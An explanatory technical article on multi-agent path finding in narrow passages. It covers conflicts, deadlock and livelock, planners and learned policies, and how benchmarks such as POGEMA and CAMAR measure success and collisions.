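# Collisions and deadlock when separately planned agents share narrow spaces

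## Agents, paths and narrow passages

Multi-agent path finding (MAPF) is the problem of moving several agents from their starting positions to their goals without collisions. The agents may be warehouse robots, drones or characters in a video game. A planner for a single robot has to find a way around fixed obstacles such as walls and shelves. When several robots share the floor, each is also a moving obstacle to the others. Two robots that each take the shortest route can still reach the same doorway at the same moment.

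Warehouses are the main application. *Real-Time Kinodynamic Multi-Agent Motion Planning* (Li, Zhang and Zardini, 2026) reports that commercial sites run hundreds of robots in a shared workspace. The survey *Where Paths Collide* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) also lists road traffic, railway scheduling and the movement of aircraft on the ground.

An agent in a narrow space can collide with another agent, get stuck, or arrive late. These are separate failures. A robot can be stuck at a door forever without colliding with another, and a robot that waits its turn and then goes through is only late.

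### The problem on a grid

*Multi-Agent Pathfinding* (Stern, Sturtevant and colleagues, 2019) gives the definition that much of the field now follows. The map is a graph, meaning a set of places and the links between neighbouring places. Each agent has a start and a goal. Time advances in steps, and at every step each agent either waits or moves to a neighbouring place. On a grid of square cells with moves in four directions, that gives five possible actions. A plan is a sequence of actions that takes an agent from its start to its goal, and a solution is one plan per agent. The solution is valid if no two plans conflict.

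Two kinds of conflict matter most here. Let π₁[x] and π₂[x] be the cells that agents 1 and 2 occupy after x actions.

- A **vertex conflict** occurs when π₁[x] = π₂[x]. Picture an empty cell with one agent to its west and one to its east. Both step into it at the same time.
- A **swap conflict** occurs when π₁[x+1] = π₂[x] and π₂[x+1] = π₁[x]. Picture two agents in adjacent cells of a corridor, face to face. Each moves into the cell that the other is leaving.

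In the swap, the two agents never occupy the same cell at the same step. The plan would therefore pass a check for vertex conflicts alone, even though two physical robots following it would collide. Many papers call a swap conflict an "edge conflict".

Most search-based planners let an agent enter a cell in the same step that another agent leaves it, provided the two are not swapping places. A line of agents can therefore move through a corridor with no gaps between them, as long as they all travel in the same direction. Most work also assumes that an agent stays on its goal cell after it arrives, so an agent whose goal lies inside a one-lane corridor blocks the corridor for other agents once it gets there.

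### Robots with a size and a speed limit

Grid agents have no volume or shape, and they move at constant speed. The continuous version of the problem gives them volume and shape and lets their speed vary. Li and colleagues describe each robot as a disk of radius r, or a ball in three dimensions. At every instant, the centres of any two robots must be more than 2r apart, and each centre must be more than r from any obstacle. Speed and acceleration have upper limits, and every robot starts and finishes at rest. The distance rule covers both grid conflicts, since two disks can't swap places along a line without overlapping.

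A grid agent can stop at the next step, but a robot with limited acceleration has to start braking earlier. A robot that moves at speed v and brakes at rate a travels v²/(2a) before it stops. At 2 metres per second, with braking of 1 metre per second squared, that is 2 metres, so two such robots heading for each other need more than 4 metres between them when they begin to brake. Li and colleagues also point out that smoothing a grid plan into a drivable trajectory can reduce the distance between robots, so robots may still collide even if the grid plan has no conflicts.

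Simulators differ in how they handle contact. *CAMAR* (Pshenitsyn, Panov and Skrynnik, 2025) presents a test environment in which the agents are also circles with speed limits. Some agents move under a force that can point in any direction, and others drive like a two-wheeled robot, with separate commands for forward speed and turning. When two force-driven agents overlap, the simulator pushes them apart and counts the collision. In CAMAR a collision lowers a score, whereas for Li and colleagues a single contact makes the whole solution invalid.

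### What makes a passage narrow

A passage is narrow if one agent fits through it but two cannot pass each other inside. On a grid, this means a passage one cell wide. In a straight corridor of width w, one disk of radius r fits if w is greater than 2r, and two can pass each other only if w is greater than 4r, because each needs its full diameter. The corridor is therefore narrow if 2r < w ≤ 4r, so a corridor that is narrow for large robots may be wide enough for two small ones to pass.

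The length of a passage matters as well as its width. *Deadlock-Free Hybrid RL-MAPF Framework for Zero-Shot Multi-Robot Navigation* (2025) uses two test maps, and many variations of both appear in this literature. One has a doorway 1.5 metres wide, and the other has a corridor of the same width that is 5 metres long and carries traffic in both directions. A robot can give way at the doorway by standing aside briefly, but in the middle of the corridor it has to back out.

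*Multi-Robot Navigation in Social Mini-Games* (Chandra, Singh and colleagues, 2025) treats a doorway as a resource with a capacity of one. Agents contend for it when the best routes of at least two of them must cross it during overlapping intervals. However narrow the doorway is, there is no conflict if the agents cross at different times or if one of them has an equally good route elsewhere.

Agents therefore have to go through a narrow passage one after another. *Neuromorphic Decision Dynamics for Deadlock-free Safe Navigation in Congested Environments* (Sinhmar, Srivastava and Leonard, 2026) formalizes this for two robots on crossing paths. The method uses each robot's position and speed to compute when it will enter and leave the shared stretch. The robots are in conflict if these time intervals overlap. Otherwise, one robot goes before the other and both are safe.

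The same arithmetic applies to a corridor with oncoming traffic. Suppose the corridor is 5 metres long, the robots move at 1 metre per second, and their own length is negligible. Robot A enters at second 0 and leaves at second 5. Robot B enters from the far end at second 3, while A is still inside, and they collide. If B instead waits outside for slightly more than two seconds, their times in the corridor no longer overlap. No planner can do better if there is no other route and A keeps its pace. Two robots going the same way could share the corridor with a gap between them.

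### Deadlock and livelock

Sometimes no such order forms. The agents may then avoid touching and still never arrive.

In a **deadlock**, agents are at a standstill because they block each other. For example, two robots meet in a one-lane corridor. Robot A is in cell 3 and needs cell 4, while robot B is in cell 4 and needs cell 3. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025), a thesis on warehouse transport, adopts four conditions for deadlock from computer science, and this example meets all of them. Each cell holds only one robot. Each robot keeps its cell while waiting for the next. Nothing can force a robot out of its cell. The robots wait in a circle, A for B and B for A. If one robot reverses out, it gives up its cell and the circle breaks.

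Agents can also deadlock where there is plenty of room to avoid it, even when a planner coordinates them, if it plans only a few steps ahead. *The Study of Highway for Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding* (2023) describes two such agents that stand face to face with their goals on opposite sides and a way round available. Over those few steps, the planner rates waiting as better than the detour, so it makes both agents wait.

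In a **livelock** the agents keep moving without making progress, so a test that looks only for motionless agents would miss it. The thesis gives the example of two storage machines that head for the same shelf location. Each detects a possible collision and retreats to let the other through, and if both then try again, this can repeat indefinitely. A livelock can also appear in a single agent's movements. *Graph Attention-Guided Search for Dense Multi-Agent Pathfinding* (2025) reports that agents under learned policies often shuttle back and forth between two positions.

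Sinhmar and colleagues trace both deadlock and livelock to a failure to settle who goes first. Symmetry makes that failure likely. Chandra and colleagues explain that two robots approaching a doorway from mirror-image positions have the same information and the same incentives. "A first" and "B first" are equally good outcomes, so the robots have no basis for choosing between them.

Experiments use a few scores to summarise how a group of agents performed. The success rate is either the share of agents that reach their goals or the share of runs in which all of them do, depending on the study. Flowtime, also called sum of costs, is the sum of the agents' arrival times. Makespan is the arrival time of the last agent.

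### Three ways of choosing movements

The methods in this field differ mainly in what information goes into a decision.

| | Information about the map | Information about other agents | When it decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent planner | The whole map | None | Before its agent sets off |
| Joint planner | The whole map | Positions and goals, or routes already planned | Before the agents set off, or again at intervals |
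| Learned policy | Usually a local view | Usually the positions of those nearby, without their plans | At every step |

An **independent planner** computes one agent's route from the map alone. Pshenitsyn and colleagues include a typical one among their baselines. It uses RRT*, a standard algorithm that grows a tree of short collision-free moves through the free space until a branch connects start and goal, and keeps improving the route as it adds branches. A simple controller then steers the agent along the route. The planner accounts for every wall, but neither it nor the controller accounts for other agents.

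A **joint planner** takes the other agents' positions or routes into account. It may plan for everyone at once, or in sequence, with each new route avoiding the agents already planned, much like obstacles that move on a known timetable. In the centralised form that Wang and colleagues describe, one planner has the positions and goals of all agents.

Joint planning can take a lot of computation. With five actions per agent, ten agents have 5¹⁰ combinations of moves at each step, almost ten million. Finding the best solution is NP-hard, which means that no known method does it efficiently in every case. *RAILGUN*, by Tang, Xiong and colleagues, gives this as a reason for the interest in learning. Joint planners can still handle large teams when they don't have to find the best solution. Li and colleagues cite one such planner that has solved grid problems with ten thousand agents.

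A **learned policy** is a trained function, usually a neural network, that maps what an agent observes to its next action. *Map-Distribution Mixture-of-Experts for Multi-Agent Pathfinding* (2026) describes the common grid version, in which the agent observes a square window centred on itself and the network returns a probability for each of the five actions. If the window reached five cells in every direction, covering 11 by 11 cells, an agent at the mouth of an eight-cell corridor would observe an empty passage even if another agent had just entered at the far end.

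*PRIMAL3* (2026) notes that a local picture of which cells are occupied does not directly show an agent that it is entering a dead end or blocking the way between two parts of the map. Because each agent selects its action separately, two agents' actions can still produce a vertex or swap conflict.

Most learned methods use a restricted view of the map so that the same network can serve any number of agents on a map of any size. One exception is a network built by Tang and colleagues, which takes in the whole map and returns an action for each cell instead of each agent.

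### How a policy learns

Learned policies for MAPF come from reinforcement learning, from imitation learning, or from a mixture of the two.

In **reinforcement learning** the agent acts in a simulator and receives a number, the reward, after each step. For path finding this is typically a bonus at the goal and a penalty for a collision. Training shifts the policy towards actions that bring more reward over the whole run. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) treats delayed consequences as central to the subject. They matter at a doorway because an agent that waits is rewarded only later, when both agents have got through.

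**Imitation learning** replaces trial and error with examples. *Learning to Communicate Locally for Large-Scale Multi-Agent Pathfinding* (2026) describes the usual procedure. A joint planner solves many problems, and researchers split its solutions into pairs, each containing one agent's local observation and the action the planner chose for that agent. Training then adjusts the network to maximize the probability it gives to the planner's actions.

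The planner used information that the network lacks. For example, it may have held an agent at a corridor entrance because of oncoming traffic beyond the agent's view. The same local observation therefore appears in the data sometimes with "wait" and sometimes with "move", and the network can at best learn how often each occurred.

In reinforcement learning, **centralised training with decentralised execution** can partly compensate for agents' limited views. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (Amato, 2024) applies the term to any training that uses information the agents will not have when they act. A common form uses a centralised critic. A critic is a function, separate from the policy, that estimates future reward, and training uses its estimates to judge whether an action turned out well. A centralised critic receives information from all the agents,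 so it can relate a poor outcome at a doorway to the positions of both robots. After training, each agent acts on its own observations, without the critic. It may have learned to be more careful at blind entrances, but it still cannot detect a robot outside its view.

The alternative is to give each agent a critic that has only that agent's information. Pshenitsyn and colleagues follow common usage and call such methods "independent". The word can mislead, because a policy trained this way still observes nearby agents and can react to them, while an independent planner cannot.

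## Why a path planned alone fails in a corridor

An independent planner sends its agent into a corridor whether or not another agent is coming from the other end, because neither the path search nor the controller that follows the path receives any information about other agents.

### From a map to a moving agent

The standard search on a grid is A*. It works outwards from the start, and for each cell it reaches, it counts the steps from the start (g) and estimates the steps remaining to the goal (h). A simple estimate is the Manhattan distance, which is the number of columns plus the number of rows between the cell and the goal. A* repeatedly picks the cell with the lowest g + h and examines its free neighbours, until it picks the goal. If h never overestimates, A* returns a shortest path.

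Suppose an agent stands at one end of a straight corridor with its goal seven cells away. At the start, g (the steps taken) is 0 and h (the estimated steps left) is 7. Each step forward adds 1 to g and subtracts 1 from h, so the sum stays at 7 and A* goes straight down the corridor. The search treats only walls as obstacles. It doesn't track time, so it can't represent a cell that another agent will occupy at step 3 and leave at step 4. Its path also never contains a wait, because waiting adds a step without bringing the agent closer to the goal.

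In continuous space, a common choice is RRT, short for rapidly-exploring random tree. Karaman and Frazzoli (2011), in *Sampling-based Algorithms for Optimal Motion Planning*, define the planning problem by three things: the space free of obstacles, the start and the goal region. RRT begins with a tree that contains only the start and repeats these steps:

1. Pick a random point in the free space.
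2. Find the point of the tree nearest to it.
3. Go from there towards the random point, up to a fixed maximum distance.
4. Check that the straight segment just travelled crosses no obstacle.
5. If it crosses none, add the new point and the segment to the tree.

RRT* adds points in the same way, but attaches each new point to whichever tree point within a certain radius gives it the shortest total route from the start. It then reconnects any neighbours within that radius that would have a shorter route through the new point. Karaman and Frazzoli prove that the path from plain RRT almost surely stays longer than the shortest one however long the algorithm runs, while the path from RRT* converges to the shortest.

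Both algorithms also find a path with probability approaching 1 as the number of samples grows, provided some path keeps a little clearance from the obstacles. These guarantees are for one robot among fixed obstacles. The "free space" includes the spot where another robot is standing and the corridor it is about to enter. Drawing more samples therefore shortens each robot's path but doesn't keep two robots from meeting.

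A path is only a line on the map, so something has to turn it into motion. A proportional-derivative (PD) controller does this with the error e, the vector from the agent to the point on the path that it should be heading for. It applies the force

F = K_p · e + K_d · (rate of change of e),

where K_p and K_d are fixed numbers called gains. The first term pulls the agent towards the target, more strongly the further away it is. The second acts as a brake when the agent approaches quickly. If another robot blocks the way, the error stops shrinking and the controller simply keeps pushing.

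Pshenitsyn and colleagues use a PD controller in their independent baselines, with paths from 50,000 iterations of RRT or 3,000 of RRT*.

| Stage | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| A* | Free and blocked cells, start, goal | A list of cells |
| RRT or RRT* | Free space, start, goal region | A chain of straight segments |
| PD controller | Target point on the path, the agent's own position and velocity | A force |

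### Two agents in a five-cell corridor

A one-lane corridor has cells numbered 1 to 5, with cell 0 at its west mouth and cell 6 at its east mouth. Agent A starts in cell 0 and has its goal one cell beyond the east mouth, while agent B starts in cell 6 and has its goal one cell beyond the west mouth. Next to each mouth is a free side cell where an agent can wait out of the way. On an empty map, each agent needs seven steps to reach its goal, and A* plans a seven-step path for each.

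After t steps, A is in cell t and B is in cell 6 − t, so both agents enter cell 3 at step 3, which is a vertex conflict. If the corridor has only four cells, the east mouth is cell 5. After two steps A is in cell 2 and B is in cell 3, and at step 3 each moves into the other's cell, which is a swap conflict. Agents that start at the same time from opposite mouths always produce a vertex conflict in a corridor with an odd number of cells and a swap conflict in one with an even number.

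The conflict disappears if B steps aside and lets A through the five-cell corridor:

| Step | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cell 0 (west mouth) | Cell 6 (east mouth) |
| 1 | Cell 1 | Side cell |
| 2 to 5 | Cells 2 to 5 | Side cell |
| 6 | Cell 6 (east mouth) | Side cell |
| 7 | Goal | Cell 6 |
| 8 to 12 | Goal | Cells 5 to 1 |
| 13 | Goal | Cell 0 (west mouth) |
| 14 | Goal | Goal |

B arrives seven steps late because A takes six steps to reach the east mouth and one more to clear it. This delay raises flowtime from 14 to 21 and makespan from 7 to 14. By the same reasoning, the delay in a corridor of n cells is n + 2 steps.

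Li, Harabor and colleagues (2021), in *Pairwise symmetry reasoning for multi-agent path finding search*, derive the general rule. They measure a corridor's length k as the distance between its mouths, which is 6 here. If the first agent reaches the far mouth at step t, the other agent can't come out at the opposite end before step t + 1 + k. With t = 6, that is 6 + 1 + 6 = 13, as in the table. If there is another route, B should take it when it adds fewer than seven steps, and otherwise wait.

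An independent planner for B would never return this plan, because it is twice as long as B's direct route and the only reason to prefer it is another agent, which the planner's input does not include.

### Waiting, backing off and replanning

Agents that keep their simple plans and sort out conflicts when they meet need a rule for doing so, and the obvious rules all fail in a corridor.

Suppose A waits w steps at the west mouth before entering. It then meets B at position 3 − w/2. Waiting one step moves the meeting point from cell 3 to the boundary between cells 2 and 3, which turns the vertex conflict into a swap conflict. Waiting two steps moves it to cell 2, and if A waits six, B collides with it at the west mouth. Waiting therefore doesn't resolve the conflict unless A also leaves the mouth and stands aside. Li, Harabor and colleagues find the same thing in a corridor with two inner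 cells. Many paths with a single wait avoid the original conflict, but each conflicts with the other agent somewhere else. The solution has one agent wait four steps outside the corridor.

Suppose instead that both agents stop whenever they are about to enter the same cell. After two steps, A is in cell 2 and B is in cell 4, with cell 3 empty between them. Both are about to enter cell 3, so both stop. Neither has moved by the next step, so they stop again, and they are in deadlock.

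If both agents back off one cell and try again, A goes to cell 1 and B to cell 5, they return to cells 2 and 4, and the cycle repeats every two steps. A longer retreat only makes the cycle longer. Even if both agents left the corridor, waited five steps and went back in, they would still meet in cell 3. This is a livelock, and it happens because two agents in mirror-image positions that follow the same fixed rule end up in mirror-image positions again.

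Replanning lets agents use some information about each other, but it still fails in the five-cell corridor. *Cooperative Pathfinding* (Silver, 2005) describes Local Repair A*, a form of replanning that was then standard in video games. Each agent plans with A*, ignoring every other agent except its immediate neighbours, and recalculates the rest of its route when it is about to move into an occupied cell. In the corridor it finds no route, because the search treats the agent in the way as a wall that cuts the map in two, although that agent might be gone a few steps later.

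If there is a second corridor next to the first, both agents back out, reroute through it, and meet again there. Silver reports that such cycles are common because every agent changes its route independently. An agent can visit the same location over and over.

*The Irrational Machine* (2025) describes "corridor thrashing", in which a single robot replans at every tick while choosing between two long corridors of almost equal cost. Tiny changes in its cost estimates reverse the ranking, so it starts into one corridor, turns back for the other and gets nowhere. This can happen even when its surroundings are effectively static, and a second robot moving in and out of the corridors would change the costs far more. Making a robot keep to its chosen corridor stops the thrashing, but two robots that commit to the same corridor from opposite ends will then deadlock.

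### Breaking the tie at random

When identical rules keep two agents in mirror-image positions at a doorway, a random choice separates them. Suppose the doorway is a single cell with one agent on each side, and chance picks which agent backs up one step while the other advances. Backing up takes that agent into a side cell, so the way is clear after one round.

In the five-cell corridor, with A in cell 2 and B in cell 4, the loser needs three steps to reach a side cell. If the agents draw a new loser at random in every round, the pair moves back and forth along the corridor in a symmetric random walk. The expected number of rounds until one agent is out is the square of the number of steps needed, here 9. In a corridor of 21 cells, where the loser needs 11 steps, it is 121. A random draw can decide who gives way, but in a long corridor the agents also have to keep to the first result until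 the loser is out, which takes 11 rounds in the 21-cell corridor.

Even this is optimistic, because both agents follow the same random draw. If each tossed its own coin, half the time they would both advance or both retreat.

Crowding makes it harder to back out. If three agents have followed B into the corridor, all three have to back out before B can. Silver tested random choices in crowded conditions, using a version of Local Repair A* in which every forced change of route raises an agent's "agitation level". The search adds random noise to its distance estimates in proportion to that level. The tests used ten maze-like grids of 32 by 32 cells, with obstacles on a fifth of the cells, and an agent failed if it collided or did not arrive within 100 turns. On the crowded maps, 20% of agents failed. Large groups built up at a key bottleneck, and the noise was not enough to get them out. With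 a joint planner on the same maps, under 2% of agents failed even when there were 100 of them, so routes existed for nearly all of them.

*Noise-enabled goal attainment in crowded collectives* (Liu, Werfel and colleagues, 2025) helps explain when noise works, although it simulates robots travelling to random goals in an open square rather than a corridor. At each step, a robot picks a random heading around the direction of its goal, with a spread σ. It stops when another robot is inside a 120-degree sector in front of it, but it can still turn. Two robots stopped face to face come free when either turns by more than 60 degrees. By the paper's formula, this takes a little over three steps on average when σ is 0.75 radians (43 degrees), and nearly 60 steps when σ is 0.4 radians (23 degrees).

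Without noise, the simulated robots stayed jammed in small clusters. Moderate noise broke up the small jams, but larger, rounder ones persisted, and at somewhat higher levels a single jam trapped almost every robot. Big jams dissolved only above a critical noise level, which depends on the number of robots. Noise also lengthens paths by a factor of about e^(σ²/2), an increase of roughly a third at σ = 0.75. Experiments with real robots showed the same behaviour.

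All of this works only if the robot has room to turn. In a one-lane corridor, a robot that turns 60 degrees away from its goal faces a wall. Noise of this kind can therefore help robots around the mouth of the corridor, but inside it the only useful direction is straight back.

### Two disks pushing head-on

In the grid example, the agents' plans are in conflict. In a continuous simulator something physical has to happen when the robots carry them out. Pshenitsyn and colleagues use a contact force that depends on the distance d between the centres of two disks. With d_min for the distance at which they just touch, its strength is

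f = f₀ · k · ln(1 + e^((d_min − d)/k)) when d < d_min, and zero otherwise.

Here f₀ sets the strength of the force and k its softness. The force acts along the line between the centres and pushes the two disks apart equally. At each time step the simulator reduces a disk's velocity by a damping factor and then adds the effects of the disk's own push and the contact force.

When two PD controllers push two such disks towards each other with equal force F, nothing slows the disks until they touch. They then press into each other until the contact force f equals F. The total force on each disk is now zero, damping takes away the remaining speed, and the disks stand still with a slight overlap. This requires F to exceed f₀ · k · ln 2, the contact force at first touch. Under a weaker push, the disks bounce apart and the controllers drive them together again. Every force acts along the corridor,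 so neither disk moves sideways.

When two robots with PD controllers push against each other in a corridor, a slightly stronger push by one may not be enough to get it through. Suppose each controller aims at a fixed point beyond the other robot, and robot A pushes robot B back a little. A is now closer to its target, so it pushes less hard, while B is further from its own and pushes harder. The pair comes to rest where the two forces are equal. Different gains move that resting point along the corridor without removing it.

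Grover, Liu and Sycara (2022), in *The Before, During and After of Multi-Robot Deadlock*, prove a similar result for robots that do avoid each other. Each robot has a desired velocity towards its goal, proportional to its distance from the goal. A safety rule changes that velocity only as much as needed to keep a minimum distance from other robots. If two robots and their goals all lie on one line, and each goal is beyond the other robot, the robots always end in deadlock, even without walls and whatever their gains. In an experiment with three real robots using this controller, a person had to intervene to end the deadlock.

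Grover and colleagues describe deadlock as a balance of forces at the edge of what the safety rule allows, so their robots stop at the minimum distance and never touch, whereas the two PD-driven disks stop in contact. Both pairs are equally stuck, but a collision counter would show zero for the robots and possibly a large number for the disks. If the disks lock together at step 20 of a 160-step episode, they stay in contact for 140 steps. The reward that Pshenitsyn and colleagues use for training subtracts 1 from each agent at every one of those steps. Counting collisions the same way would give 140 per agent for this standoff, but only one for a brief knock between two robots that both go on to reach their goals.

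### Why open space hides the problem

A fair objection to the examples above is that real robots are never perfectly symmetrical. Sinhmar and colleagues argue that exact symmetry is practically impossible because robots differ in their distances, measurements and update timing. Their method amplifies these small differences until one robot clearly goes first. Amplification matters because, as a theorem by Grover and colleagues shows, robots with unequal gains still deadlock if their controller doesn't make use of the difference.

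In open space, small imperfections can help even simple controllers. If two disks meet slightly off-centre, the contact force pushes them partly sideways, and they can slide around each other. Grover and colleagues accept that small perturbations can also free their robots from deadlock, although it may return. In a narrow corridor, the walls stop the sideways movement. *Deadlock-Free Hybrid RL-MAPF Framework for Zero-Shot Multi-Robot Navigation* argues that reactive avoidance, including velocity-based rules such as ORCA, is enough where there is ample space. In doorways and corridors, the agents have to change their order, which they can't do by stepping to one side.

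A planning mistake also causes less delay in open space than in a corridor. Two agents that meet head-on in an open part of a grid can pass if one of them sidesteps, which adds at most two steps to its path. At a right-angled crossing, one agent only has to wait one step. In these cases, separately planned routes are almost as good as coordinated ones, and a simple local rule is enough to resolve the conflicts. In Silver's experiment, when there were few agents, every method, including Local Repair A*, got all of them to their goals. With 100 agents on the map, paths under Local Repair A* were more than twice as long as the shortest possible, compared with about 20% longer for two of his joint planners.

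Small differences in timing don't help much in a corridor either, because a head start mostly changes where the agents meet. In the five-cell example, B avoids A only if it reaches the east mouth at least seven steps before or after A reaches the west mouth. The other 13 arrival times, from six steps early to six steps late, lead to a conflict. For a corridor of n cells, there are 2n + 3 such arrival times. If an oncoming agent turns up at random, with the same probability at every step, the chance of a conflict on a single crossing is as follows.

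| Length of passage | Conflicting arrival times | One arrival per 100 steps on average | One arrival per 25 steps on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cell (a doorway) | 5 | 5% | 18% |
| 5 cells | 13 | 12% | 41% |
| 20 cells | 43 | 35% | 83% |

An independent planner could thus cross a quiet doorway successfully 19 times out of 20, yet fail on most crossings of a long, busy corridor with the same algorithm. Conflicts in the long corridor are also harder to undo, because an agent blocked halfway along a 20-cell corridor has to reverse about ten cells, possibly with other agents behind it.

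Adding agents also increases encounters outside corridors. In the model by Liu and colleagues, the number of encounters on one trip is proportional to the number of other robots per unit of area. Doubling a large team in the same space therefore roughly doubles the encounters on each trip. Since twice as many robots are travelling, the total roughly quadruples when every robot makes one trip.

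## How success, coordination and flowtime are measured

*POGEMA* (Skrynnik, Andreychuk and colleagues, 2024) and CAMAR (Pshenitsyn and colleagues) score encounters between agents in nearly the same way. POGEMA uses grids on which each agent observes only its surroundings, while CAMAR uses disks in continuous space. Their scores are easy to misread when passages are narrow. For example, two agents can get a perfect coordination score even if they stand face to face in a corridor until time runs out.

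### The formulas

Let N be the number of agents, T the step limit of a run, tᵢ the step at which agent i first reaches its goal, and C the number of collisions. CAMAR defines its four scores as follows:

- **Success rate** = (number of agents within the goal radius at step T) / N
- **Flowtime** = (t₁ + t₂ + … + t_N) / N
- **Makespan** = the largest tᵢ
- **Coordination score** = 1 − C / (N × T)

An agent that never reaches its goal gets tᵢ = T. POGEMA uses the same formulas for makespan and coordination, but it doesn't divide flowtime by N, and it calls the result sum of costs. POGEMA also has a "lifelong" version of the problem, in which an agent gets a new goal whenever it reaches one. The main score there is throughput, the number of goals reached divided by the length of the run.

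Suppose two agents must pass through a corridor from opposite ends within 160 steps. The table shows five possible outcomes. Flowtime is summed over the agents, and each agent in contact adds one collision per step. The last column treats the pair as part of a team of 32 in which no other agent collides.

| Outcome | Success rate | Flowtime | Coordination, pair alone | Coordination, team of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
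| One waits outside; they arrive at steps 7 and 14 | 1 | 21 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| They touch for one step, one backs out, and they arrive at steps 20 and 30 | 1 | 50 | 0.994 | 1.000 |
| They stop face to face without touching | 0 | 320 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| They press against each other from step 20 on | 0 | 320 | 0.125 | 0.945 |
| Neither leaves its start | 0 | 320 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The coordination score measures only collisions, so an agent that never moves gets a perfect score. In CAMAR's mazes, one learned policy had a coordination score of 1.000 even though fewer than 5% of its agents were on their goals.

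POGEMA also has a cooperation score, which is separate from its coordination score. It compares sums of costs on small hand-made maps that agents can only solve by working together. A run scores zero if any agent fails to arrive. A deadlock without contact lowers the cooperation score but not the coordination score.

### One agent's success and the whole team's

For a large team, the share of runs in which every agent succeeds is a much stricter measure than the share of agents that succeed, which CAMAR uses. POGEMA reports both. In an example from its documentation, four agents move at random and score 0.25 individually and 0.0 as a team, which is consistent with one agent being on its goal and the other three not.

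If each agent fails independently with probability e, all N succeed with probability (1 − e)^N. With e = 0.001, the individual success rate is 99.9% whatever the size of the team, but the team's success rate falls quickly:

| Agents | Runs in which all succeed |
|---|---|
| 10 | 99.0% |
| 100 | 90.5% |
| 1,000 | 36.8% |

For 1,000 agents to succeed together in 99% of runs, each could fail only about once in 100,000 trips.

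Failures in a corridor are not independent, however, because a deadlock takes at least two agents and may trap everyone behind them, so the formula is too pessimistic. With 1,000 agents and e = 0.001, one agent per run fails on average. If agents failed only in pairs, there would be an average of one failed pair every two runs, and about 61% of runs would have no failures. If they failed only in jams of ten, about 90% of runs would have none. The individual success rate is 99.9% in all these cases, so a study that also reports the share of runs without failures gives some idea of whether its failures are scattered or clustered.

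An individual success rate can be ambiguous on its own, even for two agents. Pshenitsyn and colleagues test a pair that has to take turns in a narrow corridor, and two of the learned policies score 0.5. Either both agents arrive in half the runs, so the policy sometimes solves the problem, or one agent arrives every time and the other never does, so the policy never solves it.

CAMAR's makespan gives some indication of whether whole teams finish. An unfinished agent is assigned 160 steps, so a single one raises the makespan to 160. In the mazes, all 14 methods have a makespan of 160 to the nearest step, although their individual success rates range from 3% to 69%. So with every method, at least one agent in a typical maze run had still not finished at the end, and makespan is useless for ranking the methods on these maps.

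The success rate also depends on what happens to an agent after it arrives. The *Key Concepts* page of POGEMA's documentation describes a classical mode, in which agents stay on the map and must all be on their goals at the same time, and a simplified mode, in which each agent disappears when it arrives. An agent whose goal is inside a one-lane corridor blocks the corridor permanently only in the classical mode, so success rates from the two modes are not comparable on maps with such goals.

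### From a coordination score to a number of collisions

Solving the coordination formula for C gives C = (1 − score) × N × T. With 32 agents and 160 steps, N × T is 5,120. All the scores below appear in CAMAR's results.

| Printed score | Collisions per run | Collisions per agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1.000 | 0 to 2 | Under 0.1 |
| 0.997 | 15 | 0.5 |
| 0.971 | 148 | 5 |
| 0.558 | 2,263 | 71 |

For a team of 32 agents, a score of 0.997 means that about half the agents have a collision on a trip of less than three minutes, if a step lasts one second. A team with two collisions can still have a printed score of 1.000, because 1 − 2/5,120 is 0.9996, which rounds up. For 8 agents, a score of 0.997 means only about 4 collisions. CAMAR's published scores pool tasks with 8 and 32 agents.

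Pshenitsyn and colleagues count collisions per agent and per time step, so a long contact counts many times. The 148 collisions behind a score of 0.971 could come from a single deadlock, with two agents pressed together for 74 steps and the others unharmed. They could also come from 74 separate one-step knocks in a team whose agents constantly bump into each other but may still arrive on time. The score is the same in both cases, although an operator would fix them in different ways.

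Dividing collisions by agents times steps pushes scores towards 1, because most of those steps carry little risk, including all the time agents spend in open space or resting on their goals. Suppose 32 agents have 15 collisions and all arrive by step 40. The score would be 0.988 over those 40 steps, 0.997 with the usual limit of 160, and would round to 1.000 with a limit of 1,600, although the agents did the same thing each time. Collisions per passage crossed would be a better measure for narrow spaces, since waiting at the goal would not improve it.

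Averaging can hide collisions too. CAMAR reports an interquartile mean, which leaves out the highest and lowest quarters of the values and averages the rest. Its evaluation protocol first averages the 1,000 episodes of each task, so the values left out are results for whole tasks. Suppose a policy has no collisions on nine maps and 500 per run on three maps with narrow corridors. With 32 agents and 160 steps, the ordinary mean of its coordination scores is 0.976. The interquartile mean is 1.000, because it leaves out the three corridor maps as the lowest quarter. Leaving out extreme values protects a comparison from freak results, but here it removes every map that had collisions.

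### What counts as a collision

In POGEMA's standard setting, agents choose their moves at the same time but never touch. A rule called a collision shield keeps an agent in place if its move leads into a wall or off the map, or if two agents choose the same cell. Skrynnik and colleagues count these failed attempts as collisions, including attempts to swap cells and moves into walls, so an agent alone on the map can have a coordination score below 1.

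The same deadlock can produce many collisions or none. If two agents face to face in a corridor both choose "forward" at every step, the shield blocks them each time, and each blocked move counts as a collision. If they both choose "wait" instead, there are no collisions, though they are equally stuck and occupy the same cells throughout.

The shield also has several versions. POGEMA's *Collision Systems* lists three modes for two agents that want the same cell:

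- In the "block both" mode, neither agent moves.
- In the "priority" mode, which is the default, the agent with the higher index number moves and the other stays.
- In the "soft" mode, agents can overlap freely.

A success rate from POGEMA is hard to interpret without knowing which of these modes was used. In the first mode, two identical agents that step towards a one-cell-deep doorway from opposite sides block each other forever. In the priority mode, the simulator determines which agent enters first, so the policy doesn't have to, but agents can still deadlock in a longer corridor. If they are in cells 2 and 4 and both want cell 3, one of them gets it, and each then needs the cell that the other occupies. In the soft mode, agents can overlap and need not give way, so a high success rate shows only that each agent can find a path for itself.

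A perfect coordination score may also come from something other than the policy. Skrynnik and colleagues note that SCRIMP, one of the learned methods in their comparison, has a built-in tie-breaking mechanism that guarantees collision-free actions, so its coordination score comes from that mechanism. Similarly, a joint planner's score comes from its design if it only returns routes without conflicts.

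In CAMAR, a collision is physical contact. Walls consist of many small circles placed close together, so the same contact rule and training penalty of 1 point per step apply whether an agent hits another agent or a wall.

Pshenitsyn and colleagues define the coordination score C as the total number of collisions per agent and time step, but they don't state which objects count. The most natural reading is that C counts the same contacts as the training penalty, including those with walls, but it could also count only contacts between agents.

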